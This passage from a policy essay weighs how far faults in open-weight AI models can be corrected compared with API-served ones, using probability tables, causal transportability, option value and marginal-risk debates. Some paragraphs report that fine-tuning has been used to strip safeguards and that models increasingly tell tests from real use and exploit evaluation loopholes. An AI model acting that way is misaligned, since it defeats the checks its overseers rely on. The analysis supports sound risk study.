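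The increase is weak evidence that open models had caught up with the closed ones of April. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Price may have mattered more than peak ability. In AISI's tests, a long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could use it on about 70 targets for the cost of one attempt with Opus. Open models' lag doesn't protect defenders from attacks that a model several months behind can already carry out.

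Good security practice was available before September, so many victims evidently hadn't used the time they had. Some defenders also have more flaws than they can fix. In April Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software before such abilities spread. By November its public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to a critical review by the security company VulnCheck, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

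That is a repair rate of about 4%. If maintainers kept fixing 217 flaws every seven months, the rest would take about 13 years. The real backlog may be smaller, since the ledger may not yet include every fix, and many reports may have been recent. But a model can find flaws much faster than a small team of maintainers, some of them volunteers, can check each report and write a repair that breaks nothing else.

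Defenders do not have to fix every security flaw at once. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that attackers exploited about 1.4% of these flaws, much the same share as before. That is around 1,400 flaws, which would be manageable if defenders could tell in advance which ones attackers would exploit. Because the share stayed level while the total more than doubled, the number of exploited flaws must have roughly doubled too.

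Software updates can't protect people from some misuses of a published model. Someone whose photographs are online can't stop Stable Diffusion 1.5 from producing explicit images of them, and a person can still be deceived by a fraudster's convincing message. The law can punish whoever makes the image or sends the message if the police can find them, but only after the harm is done, and the model remains available.

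## What the record of closed models shows about open-weight ones

Most experience with correcting AI models after release comes from models that companies run on their own machines. Companies have released models with faults and fixed them after somebody noticed. People who are relaxed about releasing models often cite this experience to argue that the faults of future models will probably be noticed and fixed too. How far the argument applies to open-weight models depends on which parts of finding and fixing faults work the same way for both.

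### Four chances multiplied

Four things have to happen before a particular copy of a model is free of a fault. Someone has to detect the fault, someone has to make a repair, the repair has to reach the copy, and it has to stay there. The chance of all four is the product of four conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

P(corrected) = P(detected) × P(repaired | detected) × P(reached | repaired) × P(stays | reached).

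The vertical bar means "given". With illustrative figures for each step, the two kinds of model compare as follows.

| Step | API-served model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone detects the fault | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Someone makes a repair | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The repair reaches the copy | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| The repair stays in place | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| All four | 0.68 | 0.34 |

The 0.69 comes from the earlier example, in which 31% of downloaded copies were still faulty a year after the fix. The other figures are guesses. The figure for the last step is below 1 even for a model served through an API, because a later update can bring a fault back. Holders of open weights can also undo the repair with further training or return to an older file.

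Taken together, the figures give open-weight models half the chance of correction that closed models have, though no single figure looks disastrous. Detection and distribution account for most of the difference, in roughly equal parts.

The 0.34 is also an average of two very different groups. In the earlier example, 70% of holders were willing to update, and nearly all of them had done so after a year. Their copies have a 0.48 chance of correction. The other 30% never install the fix, so their copies have no chance of correction, however good the detection and the repair. The average is a fair guide to the remaining harm if this second group consists of people who missed an announcement, but if it includes the attackers, most of the harm could come from copies that will never be corrected.

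### What an overall rate leaves open

Imagine a list of 1,000 known faults, 900 of them in API-served models and 100 in open-weight ones, with a note that developers corrected 650. Someone might conclude that a fault in an open-weight model has a 65% chance of correction. But the total of 650 fits any of these cases, among many others:

| Corrected in API-served models | Corrected in open-weight models |
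|---|---|
| 550 of 900 (61%) | 100 of 100 |
| 616 of 900 (68%) | 34 of 100 |
| 650 of 900 (72%) | 0 of 100 |

In statistical terms, the open-weight rate is not identifiable from the total. For questions about cause and effect, *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines a quantity as identifiable if it has the same value in any two models of the world that fit one's assumptions and produce the same data. Here the same total is compatible with every open-weight rate from zero to 100%, and the rate for API-served models barely changes across that range.

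Counting the two kinds of model separately would solve this problem, but few open-weight cases are well documented. A total for API-served models alone is also too coarse for estimating the open-weight total, because it doesn't show how often each step succeeded. For example, the 0.68 in the first table would be the same if people detected 95% of faults and repaired 76% of those, but using that repair rate for open-weight models would lower their total from 0.34 to 0.28.

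### Which mechanisms carry over

The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim worked out when a causal finding from one population applies to another, a property they call transportability. In their main example, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well on people of the same age in both cities, the researchers can weight the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population. In an invented case, if a treatment helps 30% of younger people and 60% of older ones, it would help 39% of people in a city that is 70% young and 45% in a city that is half young.

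The method works only if the researchers know why the cities differ. Suppose they recorded language skills instead of age, and New Yorkers scored higher. The data would look the same whether New Yorkers are older or learn languages younger. The effect needs reweighting in the first case, but the Los Angeles result applies unchanged in the second.

Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of such assumptions by drawing a diagram of causes and marking wherever the two populations might differ. A result can carry over through the unmarked parts, but the marked parts must be measured in the new population. If every part is marked, nothing carries over.

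The correction of a model is a looser process than a medical trial, but the same bookkeeping applies. Detection needs a marker because open-weight developers do not see most use. Distribution needs one because holders decide for themselves whether to update, and so does the last step because holders can change the weights. Repair is the best candidate for going unmarked. If OpenAI finds that a reward based on users' ratings makes a model flatter people, Meta can avoid the same reward. The estimate for open-weight models then becomes

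P(corrected, open) = P(detected, open) × P(repaired | detected, closed) × P(reached | repaired, open) × P(stays | reached, open).

Only one of the four factors comes from the record of closed models.

Even the repair figure may be too high for open-weight models, because companies have often fixed faults without changing the weights. Anthropic fixed all three problems with Claude Code by changing the software and instructions around the model. If 40% of the repairs in the record were filters, monitors or changed instructions, and developers could not have solved those problems by retraining, the repair figure for open-weight models would fall from 0.90 to 0.54, and the total from 0.34 to 0.20. The actual drop is probably smaller, because a developer without a filter would try harder to fix the weights, and some holders of the weights would install a filter if the developer supplied one.

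The language example has a parallel in distribution. With 69% uptake, the remaining holders may never have heard of the fix, or may have heard of it and refused it, so the figure alone is not enough to predict what better announcements would achieve.

Pearl and Bareinboim also discuss surrogate endpoints, which are easily measured results that stand in for the outcome doctors care about, as cholesterol does for heart disease. A surrogate that works in one setting can mislead in another. A provider's announcement that it has fixed a model it serves is a good surrogate for the end of users' exposure to the flaw, because the two come within days of each other. But when an open-weight developer publishes a corrected checkpoint, exposure may have barely begun to fall. Counting the flaw as "fixed" in both cases makes the records of closed and open-weight models look more alike than they are.

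### Biases in the record

A result may fail to carry over because of how the cases were chosen, as well as because the populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim set selection aside as a separate problem, but it matters a good deal here because the known failures of AI models are not a random sample.

In the first table, a fault in an API-served model had a 0.68 chance of being corrected, or 0.85 if it was detected. A list of known faults includes only detected ones, so someone working from it would see the higher figure.

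Publicity widens the gap between the apparent and actual correction rates, because a company has more reason to publicize a failure it has fixed than one it can't fix. Suppose that 80% of corrected faults become public, and 30% of detected but uncorrected ones do. Developers would then appear from the public record to have corrected 94% of faults, when the true figure, counting undetected faults, is 68%.

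Most of the providers on the Silent Updates Scorecard do not mark safety-relevant changes in their release notes, so they may have fixed many faults without outsiders knowing. Some silent changes will also have introduced faults. The record could therefore understate how often providers correct their models and overstate how often they succeed in fixing the faults they find, and nobody has the data to say which error is larger.

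For predicting the future, the most important bias in this record is toward mild faults. Most users can put up with flattery, forgetfulness or unusually frequent mentions of goblins for a few days. If a fault does harm at a steady rate, a provider that removes it after five days prevents about 99% of the harm it would have done in a year. But a five-day fix does nothing to prevent a serious attack that a fault lets someone carry out on the second day. Each case would still count as one corrected failure. A long run of successful corrections is therefore good evidence that providers can handle slow, mild faults, but much weaker evidence that they can handle fast, severe ones.

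### What the power to reverse is worth

In every rollback in the record, a company needed to take something back. Economists have worked out what the ability to reverse a decision is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered projects that permanently damage the natural environment when the value of what they destroy is uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. Henry showed that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

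The planner's mistake is to ignore what could be learned before the weights are published. Suppose that publishing a model's weights brings benefits worth 10 a year, and serving it through an API brings benefits worth 6. There is a 10% chance that the model has a serious fault, which would do damage worth 50 in the second year if the weights were public. A year of use through the API would reveal the fault, and the provider could then contain it without any loss.

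| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 50 | 15 |
| Host for both years | 6 + 6 | 12 |
| Host for a year, then publish if there is no fault | 6 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 | 15.6 |

A developer who has to settle everything today would compare 15 with 12 and publish, but one who can learn more before deciding would wait. The difference of 3.6 between the last two rows is what economists call quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open when more information is coming.

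Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that postponing a decision has this value only if one learns something by waiting and can still act on it. A developer who hosted the model for a year without monitoring it would be back at 12. If hosted use had only an 80% chance of revealing the fault, waiting would be worth 14.7, slightly less than publishing at once. In this example, the trial has to catch at least 87% of such faults to justify the delay.

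The argument allows irreversible decisions. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's remark that irreversibility only reduces the benefits, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". With a fully reliable trial, the developer in the example should publish at once if the chance of a serious fault is below about 9%. Waiting can also do lasting damage. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the case of climate change, where delaying action avoids spending that might prove wasted but allows more warming. A hospital that needs to keep its records in the building goes a year without the model while the developer runs its trial.

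Rollbacks and bans are thus evidence of how often developers of closed models have needed to change course. Developers who publish weights give up the ability to roll back a model or ban its users, so successful uses of that ability are a poor argument for publishing.

### When release is the only way to learn

The economic argument changes if developers can learn about a model's faults only by publishing it. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and agree that it strengthens the case for going ahead, at least somewhat. An oil company can't know whether there is oil off the Californian coast until it drills. They thought such cases were less common in environmental decisions, where a biologist can usually study a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down.

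The same idea supports OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that when regulators learn about harms from real use, society should generally adopt AI faster so that the harms appear sooner. Economic Policy's summary for general readers, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, adds that the argument is weaker if adoption is irreversible, because people may not be able to act on what they learn. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use a different model and reach a more cautious result, that adoption should be gradual while society is still learning about the risks, typically slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can call for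 slower adoption.

A developer can learn much of what it needs to know about a model without publishing it. Millions of people can use the model through an API, and outside testers can examine the weights under an agreement. But only publication shows how people adapt a model in private, which derivatives become popular, and how many holders of the weights install a fix. Fisher and Hanemann ask how much development is needed to get information, since an oil company can drill a few exploratory wells before it builds a whole field. Similarly, a developer could publish a small model first and measure how well a correction spreads, although people may treat a small model differently from a large one.

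### Lessons for the next model

Defenders of open release can reasonably reply that developers can also correct open-weight models in the next version, and that most people will eventually move to it. If the use of an old open-weight model halves every year, its total future use will equal two more years at today's level. An accidental fault in the old model is then a temporary problem, even if nobody who holds a copy ever installs a correction.

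Open-source software suggests that voluntary updating can work tolerably well. In the 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of Drupal, a program for running websites, describes how its security team publishes each fix with an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. The team cannot force anyone to upgrade, but the owner of an unpatched site usually suffers the harm. A hospital with a model that confuses drug names has a similar incentive to update.

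This reply is convincing for faults that harm the holder or the holder's own customers, but it fails for attackers and others who prefer the faulty version. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, found this with sexual images made of people without their consent. Better safeguards in future image generators would not stop people from misusing the ones already released.

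A narrower version of the optimists' inference therefore holds for open-weight models. Developers will probably learn to avoid many of the faults they discover, and ordinary users will benefit as they switch models.

### Risk compared with what?

Other defenders of open-weight models accept that some copies will never be corrected and ask how much difference those copies make. Kapoor and colleagues argue for measuring marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond that already posed by closed models, search engines and other tools. An uncorrected model that explains something already on Wikipedia adds very little risk.

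They set out six steps for judging a particular kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how serious the risk is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

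"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", from early 2024, checked seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found that only one covered every step of the paper's risk assessment framework. It rated the added risk considerable for sexual images of real people, because fine-tuned models had made such images much easier to produce. It rated the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but that rating assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and it was made long before open-weight models could take over a simulated company network.

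The essay on Drupal uses the comparison to propose a test for governments. Its author accepts that a release is effectively irreversible, but would block one only if it made catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and if blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than move it to another country. In July 2026 the author had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, but expected one eventually. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it published gpt-oss, which Wallace and colleagues expected to cause only limited "net new harm".

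Critics mostly object to the choice of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two that a developer can compare its model with, a world that has no modern AI or one that already contains the riskiest models available. With the second baseline, each release can look safe while the total risk grows. The paper found that companies do not consistently specify which baseline they use. Özcan and colleagues criticised the gpt-oss decision on these grounds, calling the comparison a "moving target".

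*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a European transport rule that also uses the state of the art as its baseline, requiring a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. The rule makes sense for trains because a new train normally replaces an old one, but a new open-weight model is added to the older ones, which stay available.

When a provider withdraws a dangerous API-served model, the baseline for judging later models falls, and the next dangerous model stands out. A dangerous open-weight model cannot be withdrawn, so it stays in the baseline permanently and makes every later release of equal danger look harmless. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects comparisons with earlier open-weight releases as the basis for new ones, calling this a "slippery slope".

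Competition makes the problem worse. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, considers marginal risk a generally sensible measure, but notes that some companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives. Its author accepts that individual companies may have reasons to think this way, but criticises a norm that leaves everybody with unacceptable risks.

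Critics have shown that marginal risk is a bad measure when the baseline can drift, but not that it is irrelevant. If a dangerous model is already on thousands of hard drives, withholding an equally dangerous one does little good today, even if the first release was regrettable. Reporting risk against both the current baseline and a fixed one from before modern AI would show how much risk a new release adds and how far the baseline has drifted.

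Two limits of the framework matter more for correction. Kapoor and colleagues say that it does not cover unknown risks, and those are the risks for which people most need a way to change a model after release. It also addresses deliberate misuse rather than model errors. If a hospital uses a faulty model and a patient gets the wrong drug as a result, the availability of other models does not help that patient.

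### When closed models escape

Providers of API-served models don't always keep control of them, though the comparison so far has assumed they do. Meta tried to limit who could use its first LLaMA model in 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite that attempt to show that such limits are hard to enforce. Attackers can steal weights, and competitors can train their own models on a closed model's answers. If 10% of a closed model's use moved to stolen copies that nobody corrected, the chance of correction in the first table would fall from 0.68 to 0.61. A theft by one determined attacker could matter far more than its effect on that average.

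Closed models can also lose their safeguards without leaving the provider's machines. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an API, and researchers have used this to remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, reply that the provider can detect such an attack and cut off the customer, whereas nobody can do either to someone running a private copy of an open-weight model. This works only if the provider monitors fine-tuning and recognises the attack.

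A developer that controls every copy of a model can spread a fault as well as a fix. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users, reached hundreds of millions of people within two days. A hospital that runs its own copy of Llama gets a bad update only if somebody chooses to install it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that open weights can also lead to more varied models, so that fewer people depend on one system and suffer from the same fault at once. But Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications are built on a few open base models, an unresolved flaw in one model can cause related failures in all the applications that use it.

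And even the provider of a closed model can't undo harm that has already happened.

These points narrow the difference between closed and open-weight models but don't remove it. A leak turns a closed model into something like an open-weight one, but until that happens the provider can still act. The reply is strongest for companies with poor security or little monitoring, which may have little control over their models in practice.

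### What changes with more capable models

Greater capability may make some of the four steps harder and others easier. Detection before release may become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Developers will then depend more on what they see after release, when open-weight developers see least. But capable models can help people search for faults, write repairs and adapt a repair to each fine-tune. That could considerably raise the chances of correction for holders who want it, but not for those who refuse it.

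Distribution of corrections could improve because the largest models need a lot of hardware. If most copies run in a few dozen data centres, a developer has fewer people to persuade. But each copy that stays uncorrected may do more harm. Suppose a small model has 100,000 copies, of which 66,000 are never corrected, and a large one has 500 copies, of which 100 are never corrected. The large model does more harm in total if each of its uncorrected copies does more than 660 times as much harm as each of the small model's. The difference could be that large, because one copy in a data centre can serve thousands of people or run thousands of tasks at once.

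For the worst harms, the number of uncorrected copies matters less than whether anyone misuses one. If each of those 100 copies independently has a 1% chance of being held by someone who will use it for a serious attack, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. Halving the number of uncorrected copies lowers that chance only to 39%. Even this is optimistic, because attackers are the holders least likely to install a correction.

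Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. A small model without safeguards may be rude but not much more dangerous than the original. For a large model, the developer's tests of the protected version are a less reliable guide to what the model can do without safeguards.

Toh and Jain conclude that access should narrow as models become more powerful. They would keep open weights for models meant for learning, ask users of stronger models to register, and bar public downloads of the strongest. They would classify a system by its most worrying feature, so one that can act for long periods without supervision could belong in the top group even if its test scores were modest. Their reasoning about lost control is sound, but the proposal depends on whether regulators can draw these lines and enforce them in every country where developers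 publish weights.

A common fear is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of open-weight risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, but they say they will add it if such evidence appears. The person running an open-weight model can usually switch it off, just as a provider can. But if many copies had the same dangerous tendency, no single organisation could pause them all.

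### Evidence that would decide the question

Very little of the data needed to settle these disagreements exists. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. Only one family followed all four evaluation practices the paper recommends for such models, and most followed none.

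A register that listed each fault when it was discovered, before the outcome was known, would remove much of the bias in the record. Its keepers could follow every case for a year and note separately whether the developer made a repair, how many copies received it, and whether it lasted. High and rapid uptake among open-weight holders would support the optimists, but uptake that stayed at 69% year after year would not.

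The register would still lack undetected faults, but researchers can estimate their number by having two teams test the same model independently. Suppose one team finds 40 faults and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's faults, which suggests that it finds about half of all faults and that there are about 60 in total. Together the teams have found 50, so about 10 remain undetected. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to notice the same obvious faults.

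Incident reports could show whether uncorrected copies matter in practice. For each serious incident, investigators would need to establish which version of the model was involved and whether the developer had already repaired the fault. If a repair existed in only a few percent of cases, slow distribution of repairs would be a minor problem and the effort should go into detection. If one existed in most cases, better repairs would achieve little without a way to get them to people who hold copies of the model, or to protect those they might harm.

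Researchers could measure added risk directly by experiment. They could give a harmless version of the same difficult task to one group with no AI, a second with the best models already available, and a third with the new model. If the second and third groups performed about equally well, the usual marginal-risk argument would support publication. The gap between the first and third groups would show how much risk had built up over successive releases.

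The value of reversibility depends on how often providers discover a serious fault after launch that their tests missed. In the example with a fully reliable hosted trial, publishing at once was better if that rate was below about 9%, and waiting was better if it was above. Providers of closed models could supply their own rates now, because they know how many launches they have had to pause, roll back or restrict, and why. So far they have published accounts of only some of these cases.
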